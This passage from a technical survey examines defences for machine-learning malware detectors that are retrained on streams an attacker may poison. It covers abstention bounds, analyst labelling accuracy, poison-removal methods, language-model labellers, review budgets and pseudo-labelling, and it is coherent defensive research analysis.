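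The general method measures how much the remaining candidate classifiers could disagree on clean data. If much of this disagreement would remain whichever label is correct, the learner abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more disagreement, so a mistake removes a large part of it. This limits the total number of mistakes, however many inputs the attacker inserts.

The guarantees depend on the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible combination. For a linear detector, this is the number of features plus one. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, proved that a learner that knows the clean distribution can process *T* inputs with

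- at most *d* log(1 + β) / log(4/3) mistakes
- at most 2*T*/β abstentions on clean inputs, on average

for any positive β. With a million inputs, *d* = 10 and β = *T*, this means at most 480 mistakes and an average of no more than two unnecessary abstentions. The bound also holds against an attacker who adapts. But a linear detector with 1,340 features, about as many as CADE used for Android apps, would have a bound of about 64,000 mistakes. If only 1% of the million files were malicious, a detector that passed everything would make 10,000.

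A real detector does not know the clean distribution. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee without this knowledge for every class of finite VC dimension, against an attacker who fixes all the inserted inputs in advance. Blanchard and colleagues improved the guarantee to about *T*^α mistakes and *dT*^(1−α) abstentions on clean inputs, where the operator chooses α between 0 and 1. They proved that no learner can do better in general, apart from constant factors. Ignoring those factors, a million inputs with *d* = 10 and α = 1/2 give 1,000 mistakes and 10,000 abstentions on clean inputs. Setting α to 1/4 cuts the mistakes to 32 but raises the abstentions to 316,000.

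If the attacker adapts and the clean distribution is unknown, the guarantee covers only certain kinds of classifier. For a linear classifier with *p* features and *T* inputs, both bounds include a term of about *p*⁵ log⁵ *T*. Ignoring constants, this term exceeds the number of inputs when there are two features and a million inputs, so the theorem gives no useful bound for a detector of realistic size.

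The assumptions also differ from the conditions of an online security model. The clean distribution never changes, which excludes the drift that makes retraining necessary. Some classifier in the class must label every input correctly, and the labels the learner sees are always right. The learner also receives the correct label after every prediction. This suits the example that Blanchard and colleagues use, a processor that predicts which way a program will branch and soon receives the correct answer, but a malware detector that passes a malicious file may never receive the correct label.

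Yu and Blanchard point out that an abstention could prompt human review. Each abstention on an attacker's input would then take an analyst's time. A learner could meet these guarantees and still send analysts a million of the attacker's inputs.

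## Wrong labels, late labels and correct labels that still mislead

A query strategy only decides which inputs analysts see. The defence still fails if analysts label an input wrongly, or label it correctly after the model has already trained on it. Most active learning experiments skip both problems because they only simulate the analyst. Even correct labels returned promptly do not stop clean-label poisoning.

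### How accurate analysts are

In *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* (2023), Aonzo, Han and colleagues had 38 experts and 72 novices classify the same 20 Windows programs, 11 malicious and 9 benign, in an online game. Players started with a blank report on each program and lost points for each item they chose to reveal, such as its network traffic or digital signature. They had an hour for the whole set.

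On average, the experts classified 16.1 of the 20 programs correctly (80%) and took 29 minutes, or about 87 seconds per program. The novices averaged 13.7 correct in 44 minutes. Nobody got all 20 right, and experts with more years of experience did not score significantly better.

The experts mislabelled about 15% of the malware and 26% of the benign programs. Miller and colleagues had assumed the opposite pattern for their simulated reviewers. Harmless software often does things that look suspicious, and an analyst has to rule out every sign of bad intent before labelling it benign. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security incidents, cites operational data with the same imbalance, in which analysts typically recognise 85–90% of real incidents but dismiss only 70–80% of false alarms. Mistaking harmless programs for malware would help an attacker who wants a detector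 to block legitimate software.

The game does not measure the error rate in everyday work. Aonzo and colleagues deliberately included difficult programs and charged players for information, which probably lowered the scores. But they also made sure that every report held enough evidence for a correct verdict, which analysts can't count on in real work.

Analysts can also disagree widely. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026), working analysts decided which security alerts to escalate. On one unranked queue, three of them escalated 62%, 17% and 24% of the alerts, and their agreement was close to chance. They were not labelling training data, but a detector trained on the first analyst's decisions would flag far more alerts than one trained on the second's.

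Analysts' errors also limit how much review is worth doing. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) modelled an alert system whose analysts are right 90% of the time. Raising the share of alerts they reviewed from 12% to 100% cut the false alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but it also cut detection from 97.1% to 88.5%. Detection fell because the system had caught nearly all the attacks by itself, and the analysts then dismissed about a tenth of them.

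### Asking several analysts

Suppose three analysts label each file independently and each is right 90% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right (0.9³ = 0.729) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243), so the majority label is correct 97.2% of the time.

Real analysts' errors are not independent, because some files mislead most people. In the malware game, more than 60% of the experts misjudged the same three programs. These were a virus that inserts itself into other files, a component of the video game Fallout 4, and a harmless keyboard-shortcut tool that the researchers wrote, which intercepts keystrokes as some spyware does. Most experts got each of the other 17 programs right, so a majority vote among all 38 experts would have scored 17 out of 20, less than one program better than the average expert. If their errors had been independent, the vote would almost never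 have been wrong.

The table shows how a shared blind spot affects a panel of three analysts. In the second column, each analyst is still right 90% of the time overall, but is right 96% of the time on nine-tenths of the files and 36% of the time on the rest.

| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst is right | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| The majority of three is right | 97.2% | 92.5% |
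| All three agree | 73.0% | 82.7% |
| Unanimous labels that are wrong | 0.1% | 3.2% |

On the difficult files, the panel's majority vote is right only 30% of the time, less often than a single analyst. An attacker who learns which kinds of file analysts misjudge can send only those, and a panel would then make the labels worse while using three times as many reviews.

#### Allowing "unknown"

When analysts on a panel disagree about a file, the system can label it "unknown" and keep it out of training. As the table shows, unanimous labels are very reliable when analysts' errors are independent and somewhat less reliable when analysts share a blind spot. However, excluding disputed files removes the difficult examples, which may be the most useful for training.

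A single analyst can also answer "unknown", but this removes only the errors the analyst suspects. On average, the experts in the game made 4.0 mistakes and said they were unsure about 3.6 answers, but 49% of them made more mistakes than they had doubts, and one made seven mistakes while doubting three answers. The game recorded how many answers each player doubted but not which ones, so the doubted answers may have been correct.

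#### Weighting labels by confidence

Analysts can also rate their confidence in each label. Chung, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Implementing Active Learning in Cybersecurity* (2023) with ten analysts at a financial services company, who looked for employees sending company data to outside email accounts. Each analyst labelled 20 emails a day for eight working days, at about 30 seconds per email. Privacy rules hid the message bodies and attachments, so the analysts relied on details such as subject lines and file names. Another team with full access prepared the correct labels for testing.

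The analysts rated their confidence *c* from 0 to 10, and the researchers converted each answer into a score for how likely the email was to be a violation:

- 10 − *c* if the analyst called the email normal
- (*c* + 10)/2, rounded, if the analyst called it a violation

An email called "normal" with a confidence of 9 therefore scores 1. The researchers gave "violation" answers a minimum score of 5 because analysts were usually less confident when flagging an email. At low confidence, the formula can oddly score a "normal" answer above a "violation" answer, since "normal" with a confidence of 3 scores 7 and "violation" with a confidence of 2 scores 6.

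Models trained with these scores consistently outperformed models trained on plain yes-or-no labels, but Chung and colleagues think the gain probably came from a more even balance of classes during evaluation. The link between confidence and the value of a label also varied between analysts. For one analyst, higher average confidence went with a bigger improvement in the next model (a correlation of 0.83), but for the others together the correlation was 0.24 and not statistically significant. Weighting labels by confidence therefore requires knowing which analysts' confidence is reliable.

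Five of the analysts trained one model together, and it did no better than the models trained by individuals. Their agreement tended to fall over the eight days, when they received no feedback and did not consult one another. The rule for combining their answers may also have limited the model's performance, because two votes out of five were enough to flag an email. If each analyst wrongly flags 10% of normal emails and their errors are independent, at least two of the five will flag a given normal email 8% of the time, little better than one analyst alone. A majority rule would cut this to about 1%. Chung and colleagues recommend training analysts to a common standard first, or relying on those who do best in a trial.

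### An interface that helps analysts stay consistent

In *End-to-End Active Learning for Computer Security Experts*, Beaugnon, Chifflier and Bach (2018) criticise research that treats analysts as oracles and overlooks the software they use. For their own system, ILAB, they designed the query strategy and the interface together. Analysts using ILAB label each input as malicious or benign and also assign it to a family, such as emails from the same spam campaign.

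In the researchers' tests, each round had 100 queries. Ten were the inputs nearest the decision boundary. To choose the other 90, ILAB estimated which family each input belonged to and picked both typical and unusual members of each family. An unusual member may belong to a family that nobody has labelled yet, while labelling a typical one shows whether the model is confidently wrong. ILAB also chooses queries this way among inputs that the model classifies as benign, so analysts see some of the confident benign classifications that uncertainty sampling leaves out.

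When ILAB chooses an input because it is typical of a family, the interface suggests that family and preselects it. It makes no suggestion for uncertain or unusual inputs, because the model is unreliable on them and could mislead the analyst. Analysts can review their earlier labels, and an editor lets them merge families or switch a whole family from malicious to benign. Analysts who change their minds can then correct many labels in one action, but a mistaken switch would mislabel the whole family.

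Four security experts with little or no knowledge of machine learning each used ILAB for roughly an hour and a half or longer. They worked on one day of network traffic from about 464,000 external addresses. Each expert answered 200 or 300 queries, taking an average of 18 to 35 seconds per query. They waited less than five seconds between rounds because ILAB prepared most of the queries while they answered the first few.

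The experts disagreed about whether misconfigured machines were anomalous, so there were no agreed answers to measure accuracy against. The test showed that experts could work with ILAB, but not that it made their labels more accurate. All four ended up with fewer families than they had created, and said the editor helped them stay consistent. ILAB's design assumes that nobody is trying to mislead the analyst and that a trusted expert labels the data before the detector goes into service.

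One expert kept families that the detector had no features to distinguish, which made the model worse. A similar mismatch appeared in the malware game. Experts relied mainly on what a program did when run, while the two machine-learning models that Aonzo and colleagues tested often relied on properties of the file itself. When the researchers gave these models only the information that experts had consulted, the models did worse than random guessing. An analyst can reach the right verdict from evidence that the detector never receives, and the detector then learns little from the label.

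### When a labeller is malicious

*Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks* (Lin, Luley and Xiong, 2021) considers a labeller who lies. It uses images instead of security data, and the model only has to tell airplanes from frogs. Ten of the eleven simulated labellers made random mistakes 5% of the time, and the eleventh deliberately labelled airplanes as frogs.

The system keeps a secret set of labelled images for testing. After each batch of new labels, it retrains the model and tests it on this set. If accuracy drops by more than a chosen amount, three other labellers relabel the batch, and the system discards any image on which they disagree. If all three agree with one another but not with the original labeller, the system places less trust in that labeller.

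With this defence, the model reached 89% accuracy using about a third of the 3,000 training images. A model trained on randomly selected images without these checks stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, even after using all 3,000. The comparison does not isolate the effect of checking labellers, because the defended system also chose more varied images and trained on extra artificial ones. The 50% accuracy is also surprisingly low, because the malicious labeller would have mislabelled only about 9% of the airplanes if the labellers had shared the work equally.

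The secret test set would be hard for a security team to maintain, because it needs correct labels and must keep up with drift. It may also miss targeted poisoning, which barely changed the overall scores in Kaspersky's experiment and so might not trigger relabelling. Lin and colleagues tested a targeted attack and found that their system matched the accuracy of random selection with half the labels. But a targeted attack can succeed while barely changing overall accuracy, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether the defence stopped the attack.

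### While the label is pending

Before Chung and colleagues' study, one analyst at the company spent about two working days each week reviewing emails, so an email could wait several days for a label. Suspicious emails then went to a second team, which sometimes spoke to the sender's manager.

While an input waits for a label, the system has to decide separately whether to let it through to the user and whether to train on it. A mail filter might deliver a doubtful message to avoid delaying business but keep it out of the training set until an analyst has labelled it.

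Training on a provisional label is risky even if the label is later corrected. Suppose a detector retrains every Monday and human labels take ten days. Malware that arrives on a Wednesday and is provisionally labelled benign enters the next Monday's training set. The correct label arrives five days after that retraining, so one model trains on the error and stays in use for a week. If the malware arrives on a Saturday, two successive models train on the error. An attacker who needs only a few days of access could finish before the correction takes effect.

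Waiting for final labels means the detector learns about new malware later. But in Miller and colleagues' tests without human review, the detector caught more malware when it waited a week for those labels than when it trained on the verdicts available immediately. Poisoning would strengthen the case for waiting.

Holding back every unreviewed input from training would leave the detector with almost no benign examples, so an operator would have to hold back only those already selected for review. Even then, reviewers label the easy cases first, so the training set may lack difficult but harmless software for a while. If no label arrives, the input should stay out of training. If unlabelled inputs counted as benign after a deadline, an attacker could overload the queue to get malicious inputs into the training set as benign.

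If each update continues from the previous model, correcting a stored label after training does not remove the wrong label's effect on the model. The operator would need to retrain from a version saved before the wrong label was used, which requires a record of when each label entered training.

### When the label is correct but the example is harmful

Clean-label poisoning works through an example's features, so confirming that the label is correct does not stop the attack. The operator also has to check what the examples have in common and where they came from, and remove the harmful ones from training.

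#### Inspecting features and removing examples

*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) introduces a five-step automatic check for poison hidden among benign training examples.

1. It finds the features that best separate malicious from benign examples and ignores the rest. For Windows programs, it keeps 16 of about 2,300.
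2. It groups the benign examples by these features. Poisoned examples tend to end up together because they share the attacker's pattern.
3. It assumes that the largest group is clean and trains a model on that group and all the malicious examples.
4. It adds the groups that the model already predicts well, retrains and repeats. Poisoned groups fit badly, so they tend to be left until last.
5. It stops after adding 80% of the groups and removes the rest from training.

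A second version removes groups whose fit improves unusually sharply after the model trains on them. The table gives the attack success rate on Windows programs, which is the share of malware carrying the attacker's trigger that the poisoned model misses but a clean model would catch.

| Poisoned share of training data | No defence | Last 20% of groups removed | Groups with a sharp improvement removed |
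|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.5% | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 34.3% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| 2% | 59.4% | 21.0% | 6.4% |
| 4% | 98.7% | 6.2% | 7.0% |

The defended models had an F1 score of 0.98, but their false positive rate was about 2%, which is high for an antivirus product. On botnet traffic, removing the last 20% of groups cut attack success from 51–88% to at most 6.5%, with F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.97. The researchers also tried to save useful data by keeping the suspicious examples and overwriting their important features with values from clean ones. On Windows programs with 2% poisoning, this raised the attack success rate from 59% to 68%.

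Severi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could adapt to their defence. They designed it to work without human-verified data because checking security data by hand is expensive. The groups it removes contain clean examples as well as poison, and analysts could help recover the clean ones. With 1,000 groups, a number some of the experiments exceeded, an analyst could review two examples from each of the last 200, or 400 in total, and restore the groups that seem harmless. The researchers did not test this, and it would work only if analysts could recognise the attacker's pattern.

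#### Tracing an error to its source

An operator can also work backwards from a misclassified input to the training examples responsible, as *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) does for neural networks. The method groups the training data by its effect on the model, then makes the model forget one group at a time. If the error remains, the attack did not need that group, and the method sets it aside. A group contains poison if forgetting it makes the error much weaker. The method repeats this on smaller groups until only the responsible examples are left.

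In a clean-label attack on a Windows malware classifier, the method found 98.2% of the poisoned examples, and 99.2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The researchers also adapted two existing defences for the same task. Only 2.1% of the examples flagged by the first were poisoned, and the second found no poison.

If the operator has logged the origin of every training example, they can use the traced examples to identify which supplier or compromised server the poison came from. They can then cut off that source and check everything else it supplied. Shan and colleagues describe this use of provenance records but measured only the tracing. Their method needs someone to notice the error first, which could be an analyst who recognises malware that the detector passed. The method withstood attempts to evade it in their tests, but those tests did not include the malware attack.

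### Replacing the analyst

*Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can manipulate antivirus verdicts, which can stand in for analysts' labels. False verdicts can also mislead people. One benign program in the malware game had five false antivirus detections. Among players who looked at them, 82% of experts but only 32% of novices judged the program correctly. Experts did better on a malicious program with no detections, which all 28 who checked the verdicts recognised as malware. Analysts would give the operator a more independent check if they recorded their own judgement before seeing the antivirus results.

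Language models can now do some of the analyst's work. *Trident* gave sandbox reports on 500 malicious and 500 benign Windows programs to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which recognised 96.2% of the malware but wrongly flagged 8.8% of the benign programs. Gemini did better than the experts in the game, but the game included deliberately difficult programs and charged players for information. One of Gemini's false alarms was a properly signed program that changed the computer's internet proxy settings. A rule for the same behaviour matched 2.3% of the known benign programs, although the behaviour seems suspicious in isolation.

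The full system corrects for this by having Gemini write detection rules and discarding any rule that matches a known benign program. Of 13,998 rules, 8,648 passed this and other checks. The system takes a majority vote of the rules, Gemini's own verdict and a conventional classifier. Over the following twelve months of data, it had an average F1 score of 0.982 and a false positive rate of 0.03%. The conventional classifier, retrained every month with correct labels for a random 1% of the previous month's files, had an F1 score of 0.978 and a false positive rate of 0.08%. The full system therefore needed no new human labels after the first month to perform at least as well as active learning, but the test included no poisoning.

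The system still depends on the labels from that first month. If they mark malware as benign, the system will discard every rule that matches it. The system also needs a sandbox report on each file, which can take five minutes or more, and some malware detects the sandbox and behaves harmlessly. The malware that the rules missed tended to have much shorter reports. Relying on a company's model brings further problems. Gemini's content restrictions stopped it from judging a few of the malicious files, and Google withdrew access to the version used in the study, so the researchers had to run a later experiment on its successor.

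That experiment tested whether Gemini had memorised the older malware. The researchers generated new rules and tried them on 589 malicious programs that first appeared in 2026, after the model's training data ended. The rules caught 93.9%, compared with 94.2% in the main test. They could not collect new benign programs, so they did not recheck the false positive rate.

The AI agent that investigates security incidents in *SIR-Bench* was also better at recognising real incidents than at dismissing false alarms. It recognised 97.1% of real incidents, more than analysts typically do, and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms, which is within the usual range for analysts.

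Outside security, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared active learning using human labels with having a language model label a whole collection of TikTok comments for hate speech. Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were considerably better, at about a tenth of the cost. Qwen3.5, an open-weight model the researchers ran on their own hardware, matched the human labels. With such a model, a security team would not have to depend on a vendor's service, but the study did not examine attempts to corrupt the classifier.

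If one language model labels everything, any systematic error it makes affects every input of that kind, and asking the same model three times is unlikely to help. Analysts can estimate how often it is wrong by labelling a random sample themselves, without seeing its answers.

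## What review costs and how much of the stream it covers

Even a perfect analyst can correct only the inputs that reach the review queue. The defence depends more on the share of the attacker's inputs that analysts review than on the share of all inputs they review, and the two shares can be very different.

### Coverage of the stream and coverage of the poison

If N inputs arrive and analysts review B of them, they cover B/N of the stream. If P of the inputs are poisoned and analysts review K of those, they cover K/P of the poison, and the rest escapes review. An operator can calculate B/N from the system's records but usually cannot calculate K/P, because only the attacker knows P.

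If 10,000 inputs arrive in a day, 50 of them poisoned, and analysts review 80, they cover 0.8% of the stream. If they choose inputs at random, each poisoned input has a 0.8% chance of being reviewed, so they see 50 × 0.008 = 0.4 poisoned inputs a day on average. A query strategy can raise or lower that chance.

| Chance of review, compared with random choice | Poisoned inputs reviewed | Coverage of the poison |
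|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.04 | 0.08% |
| The same | 0.4 | 0.8% |
| 20 times | 8 | 16% |
| 125 times (the maximum) | 50 | 100% |

All four rows use 80 reviews. The multiplier depends on the attack as well as the query strategy. With uncertainty sampling, it may be high for poison near the decision boundary and close to zero for malware that the model confidently classifies as benign. An operator could estimate the multiplier for a known attack by adding imitations to the stream, counting how many reach the analysts and deleting them all before training.

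### Why a review budget does not transfer

Miller and colleagues' detector came close to its best performance with 80 reviews a day. It received 1.1 million programs over two and a half years, or about 1,200 a day, so the reviews covered about 6.6% of new programs. McAfee was receiving more than 300,000 a day at the time. Eighty reviews would cover less than 0.03% of that stream, and even a rule with a multiplier of 20 would reach only about 0.5% of the poison. Covering 6.6% would take nearly 20,000 reviews a day.

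The simulated reviewer also had fewer unclear cases to resolve than the size of the stream suggests. Only 68,086 programs had no detections from any antivirus engine when they first appeared, and 80 reviews a day for eighteen months is about 43,700 reviews. The comparison is rough, because programs with a few detections may also have been candidates for review, but it helps explain why further reviews added so little.

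The same monthly labelling budget can also cover very different shares of the stream in different experiments. Haque and colleagues tested CITADEL with 400 labels a month on four collections of Android apps. The monthly arrivals below are averages estimated from the yearly counts.

| Collection | Apps a month | Share labelled | F1 score | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMDA | 7,300 | 5% | 0.777 | 24% |
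| APIGraph | 4,100 | 10% | 0.935 | 10% |
| Chen-AZ | 2,000 | 21% | 0.827 | 24% |
| MaMaDroid | 830 | 48% | 0.449 | 53% |

The collection with the highest coverage, nearly half the stream, had the worst result because its detection problem was harder. Its apps come from LAMDA, but the researchers described them with different features and kept a much smaller proportion of malware.

### Where the figure of 80 a day comes from

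Miller and colleagues used 80 reviews a day as an experimental budget for a simulated reviewer and did not measure anyone's workload. Three later papers cite them but treat the figure as a measured limit. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the capacity of an average company and compares it with up to 10,000 apps submitted to Google Play each day. *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the capacity of one typical analyst. Haque and colleagues also present it as what analysts can manage.

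Studies with real people suggest how much review time could vary. Experts averaged 87 seconds per program in Aonzo and colleagues' malware game, a rate at which 80 programs would take just under two hours. At the 30 seconds per email in Chung and colleagues' study, 80 emails would take 40 minutes. Both studies, from 2023, gave people prepared evidence and a simple question to answer. If an investigation takes half an hour, 80 of them fill a working day for five analysts.

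### A model of the costs

Analysts' time is only part of what review costs. The total over a day can be written as

cost = *a*R + *d*H + *m*M + *f*F

where R is the number of reviews, H the hours for which the system holds back harmless inputs, M the number of missed attacks and F the number of false alarms. The letters *a*, *d*, *m* and *f* are the cost of one of each.

Another review is worth doing if it costs less than the losses it prevents. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical stream of 1,200 files a day, 100 of them malicious, and assumed costs of $20 per review and $500 per missed attack. It uses the detection rates that Miller and colleagues measured at a fixed false positive rate. The comparison leaves out false alarms, because their number stays the same, and delay, because the system did not hold back any files.

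| Reviews a day | Attacks missed | Cost of reviews | Cost of missed attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | $0 | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| 10 | 23 | $200 | $11,500 | $11,700 |
| 80 | 11 | $1,600 | $5,500 | $7,100 |
| 1,200 (every file) | 9 | $24,000 | $4,500 | $28,500 |

Each of the first ten reviews prevents $250 of losses, and each of the next seventy prevents about $86. Further reviews prevent less than a dollar each on average, so labelling every file costs twice as much as labelling none.

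This calculation greatly understates the value of some reviews when an attacker is poisoning the stream, because keeping one poisoned file out of the training data can also prevent errors in later models. Average detection rates measured on a stream without an attacker do not include this benefit. An attacker can also make review more expensive by flooding the queue.

Rejection reduces missed attacks but adds delay. If the system holds 100 harmless files for six hours each, H rises by 600 hours. Alam and colleagues track users' exposure to missed attacks with a running monthly total of missed malware. They note that queues for sandbox analysis and a shortage of analysts can delay labels.

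More frequent retraining takes more computing power, but this was no great obstacle for Miller and colleagues, who processed their entire dataset in ten hours on 40 processor cores. Retraining more often improved detection, though the benefit began to diminish at intervals of around two weeks. Analysts review 80 of 1,200 files a day regardless of the interval, so coverage stays the same. A longer interval gives them more time to finish before the next model trains, but it also keeps a poisoned model in service for longer.

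### Learning when to ask an analyst

Under a fixed budget, analysts review the same number of inputs in a quiet month as in a busy one. McFadden and colleagues trained a detector called DRMD to decide for itself when to send an Android app to an analyst. It labels each app benign or malicious, or rejects it and leaves the verdict to an analyst. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward.

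Earlier detectors of this type treated a series of files as linked decisions, as if the verdict on one file influenced which file came next. DRMD treats each app as a separate decision. This approach scored higher in 74 of 100 comparisons, with an average gain of 2.3 points on the researchers' 100-point scale.

#### The reward and the rejection cost

A correct verdict earns a reward and a wrong one loses the same amount. The amount is the product of two weights:

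- a class weight of 10 for malware and 1 for benign apps, because about a tenth of the apps are malicious
- a time weight of half the number of months since the first training app, with a minimum of one half, so that recent apps count for more

An app from month eight has a time weight of 4, so a verdict on it is worth 40 points if the app is malware and 4 if it is benign.

The reward for rejection depends on the verdict that the detector would otherwise have given. If that verdict would have earned *r*, and *c* is the rejection cost, then rejecting the app earns

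- −*c* − 10*r* if the verdict would have been right
- −*c* − 0.1*r* if it would have been wrong, in which case *r* is negative

McFadden and colleagues tested costs of 0, 0.1 and 1. They write the last two as -0.1 and -1 but treat them as penalties. With a cost of 1, the rewards for an app from month eight are as follows.

| App | Right verdict | Rejecting a right verdict | Wrong verdict | Rejecting a wrong verdict |
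|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | +40 | −401 | −40 | +3 |
| Benign | +4 | −41 | −4 | −0.6 |

The reward formula reduces the penalty for a mistake when the detector rejects, but it penalises needless rejection heavily. If the preferred verdict on a malicious app is wrong, switching to the opposite verdict scores 40 and rejection scores 3. If the preferred verdict is right, switching scores −40 and rejection scores −401. Switching always scores higher than rejection, so a detector that maximised this reward perfectly would never consult an analyst.

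The trained detector did reject apps, often hundreds a month, so its rejection rate must be partly due to imperfect training. An operator could not expect to get the right number of reviews just by setting *c* to the price of an analyst's time.

#### Scoring performance over time

The researchers trained on the first year of each of two app collections and tested on the rest. Transcendent is the collection from Barbero and colleagues' rejection tests, and Hypercube has 159,839 apps from 2021 to 2023. They described each app with 10,000 features from the Drebin set and, separately, with 379 from the smaller Ramda set. They took labels from VirusTotal, using four detections as the threshold for malicious.

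They scored each detector by area under time (AUT), which averages its performance over the test months. If F₁ to F_N are the monthly F1 scores, then

AUT = (1/(N − 1)) Σ (F_k + F_{k+1})/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7, the same as three months at 0.7. Because AUT is an average, a short attack may barely change it. If poisoning cut the F1 score from 0.8 to 0.4 for one month in the middle of a two-year test, AUT would fall by only 0.017.

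#### Gains with and without review

The table gives AUT on a scale of 0 to 100. The figure in brackets is DRMD's lead over the best of three conventional classifiers with the same budgets. In these tests, DRMD only classified apps, and a separate uncertainty rule chose which ones to reject or label each month. Four hundred apps are about 9% of a month's arrivals in each collection.

| Apps rejected or labelled a month | Hypercube, Drebin | Hypercube, Ramda | Transcendent, Drebin | Transcendent, Ramda |
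|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 (−3.7) | 44.4 (+10.5) | 58.0 (+5.4) | 49.7 (+8.6) |
| 400 rejected | 74.9 (+6.1) | 51.5 (+37.2) | 62.7 (+12.5) | 55.0 (+19.1) |
| 400 labelled for retraining | 77.4 (+1.8) | 51.5 (+6.2) | 73.4 (−8.2) | 60.4 (−2.9) |
| 400 rejected and 400 labelled | 86.0 (+10.8) | 57.5 (+32.1) | 77.5 (+2.9) | 66.2 (+8.5) |

Across all their settings, McFadden and colleagues report average leads of 5.2 points for classification alone, 14.5 with rejection, and 10.1 with rejection and active learning. The leads varied widely, and each setting had only one run.

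Some of DRMD's largest leads came from sharp falls in the conventional classifiers' scores. On Hypercube with the Ramda features, rejecting 400 apps a month raised DRMD's score by 7 points, while the best conventional score fell from 33.9 to 14.3. The conventional classifiers had probably detected much of their malware with low confidence, so rejecting doubtful apps removed many of their correct detections. DRMD trailed on Transcendent with the richer Drebin features and 400 labels a month, scoring 73.4 against a conventional classifier's 81.6.

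When DRMD itself determined which apps to reject, it beat the best conventional classifier in 11 of 12 settings, by 18.7 points on average. The researchers then retrained it on the apps it had rejected, so its rejections determined how many labels it used. On Hypercube, with a rejection cost of 0.1, it used 947 labels a month with the Ramda features and 8 with the Drebin features of the same apps. On Transcendent, with the Drebin features and a rejection cost of 1, it used fewer than three a month and scored 53.7, lower than the version that was never retrained.

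The researchers fixed this by restoring a monthly labelling budget. If DRMD rejected too few apps, the system added uncertain ones, and if it rejected too many, only some were labelled. DRMD then led in 41 of 48 settings, by an average of 12.3 points. The experiments included no poisoning, and DRMD would probably not reject apps that poisoned data had trained it to accept.

### Stretching a few labels with pseudo-labels

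Even with 400 human labels a month, most of the stream remains unlabelled. Pseudo-labels let the detector learn from the unlabelled part, and combining them with human review might limit the failures of self-training.

Alam and colleagues combined ADAPT, their self-training method, with 50 human labels a month. They used boosted decision trees on two Android datasets, where those labels covered about 4% and 2% of the samples that arrived each month.

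| Labels used | Apps from 2020–2021: F1 | Malware missed | False positive rate | Apps from 2013–2018: F1 | Malware missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 chosen at random | 0.625 | 47.7% | 0.57% | 0.792 | 24.2% | 0.98% |
| 50 chosen by uncertainty | 0.813 | 29.0% | 0.14% | 0.887 | 15.8% | 0.36% |
| 50 chosen by uncertainty, plus pseudo-labels | 0.817 | 27.8% | 0.16% | 0.894 | 9.6% | 0.79% |

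Choosing the human labels well helped far more than adding pseudo-labels. On the older apps, pseudo-labels cut missed malware by two-fifths but more than doubled the false positive rate. In a stream with that collection's mix of apps, 62 extra detections would come with about 54 extra false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on *m* and *f* in the cost model.

The false alarms probably come from ADAPT's confidence thresholds. For the boosted trees, the starting threshold was 0.97 for a benign pseudo-label and 0.70 for a malicious one. In tests without human labels, wrong malicious pseudo-labels were much more common than wrong benign ones, and they increased after about four years. The strict benign threshold makes it harder for malware to enter training as benign, but the looser malicious threshold would help an attacker who wants the detector to block legitimate software.

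#### Learning from altered copies

CITADEL starts with human labels for 40% of its initial training data and then adds a monthly review budget. It learns from an unlabelled app by making two altered copies. In the first, it flips about 1% of the app's features at random and classifies the result. If the model's confidence is at least 95%, the prediction becomes the pseudo-label for the second copy, which has about 5% of its features flipped.

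Training on altered copies of an app can teach the model about new features. If a malicious app has one feature the model recognises and one that was not in its training data, the altered copy may lose the familiar feature, so the model must use the new one to give the same label. But an attacker could try to plant a backdoor by submitting harmless apps that all carry a rare marker. The model would confidently label them benign, and training on copies with other features changed could teach it to associate the marker with harmless software.

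With 50 human labels a month, CITADEL had an F1 score of 0.901 on APIGraph, compared with 0.892 for an older method by Chen and colleagues. On Chen-AZ, the scores were 0.727 and 0.695. On LAMDA, the gap was much larger (0.709 and 0.374), but the older method flagged 94% of benign apps, so it had effectively stopped working as a detector.

Haque and colleagues also added parts of the system one at a time, using 400 human labels a month. On APIGraph, CITADEL without monthly review scored 0.672. Adding randomly chosen human labels raised this to 0.799, and choosing them by margin raised it to 0.923. The full system scored 0.935. On LAMDA, the corresponding scores were 0.309, 0.361, 0.757 and 0.777. As with ADAPT, which samples people labelled made a large difference. No version used human labels without pseudo-labels, so the separate contribution of the pseudo-labels is unknown.

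#### Borrowing a label from a similar file

SEED, Amalapuram and colleagues' method, searches stored human-labelled examples for one that resembles the new file and trains the model to give both the same output. If it finds no close match, it leaves the new file out of training. SEED in effect gives the new file the matching example's label instead of the model's own verdict, so malware that resembles a stored benign program can still train the model towards the wrong answer.

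Its query strategy is almost the reverse of selecting files by drift score. Half the budget goes to the files closest to known benign examples and half to those closest to known malware. When the researchers selected the most distant files instead, most were benign and the detector became biased. The closest-file rule could show analysts some malware disguised as ordinary software, but a great deal of genuine software would also qualify for the same review slots.

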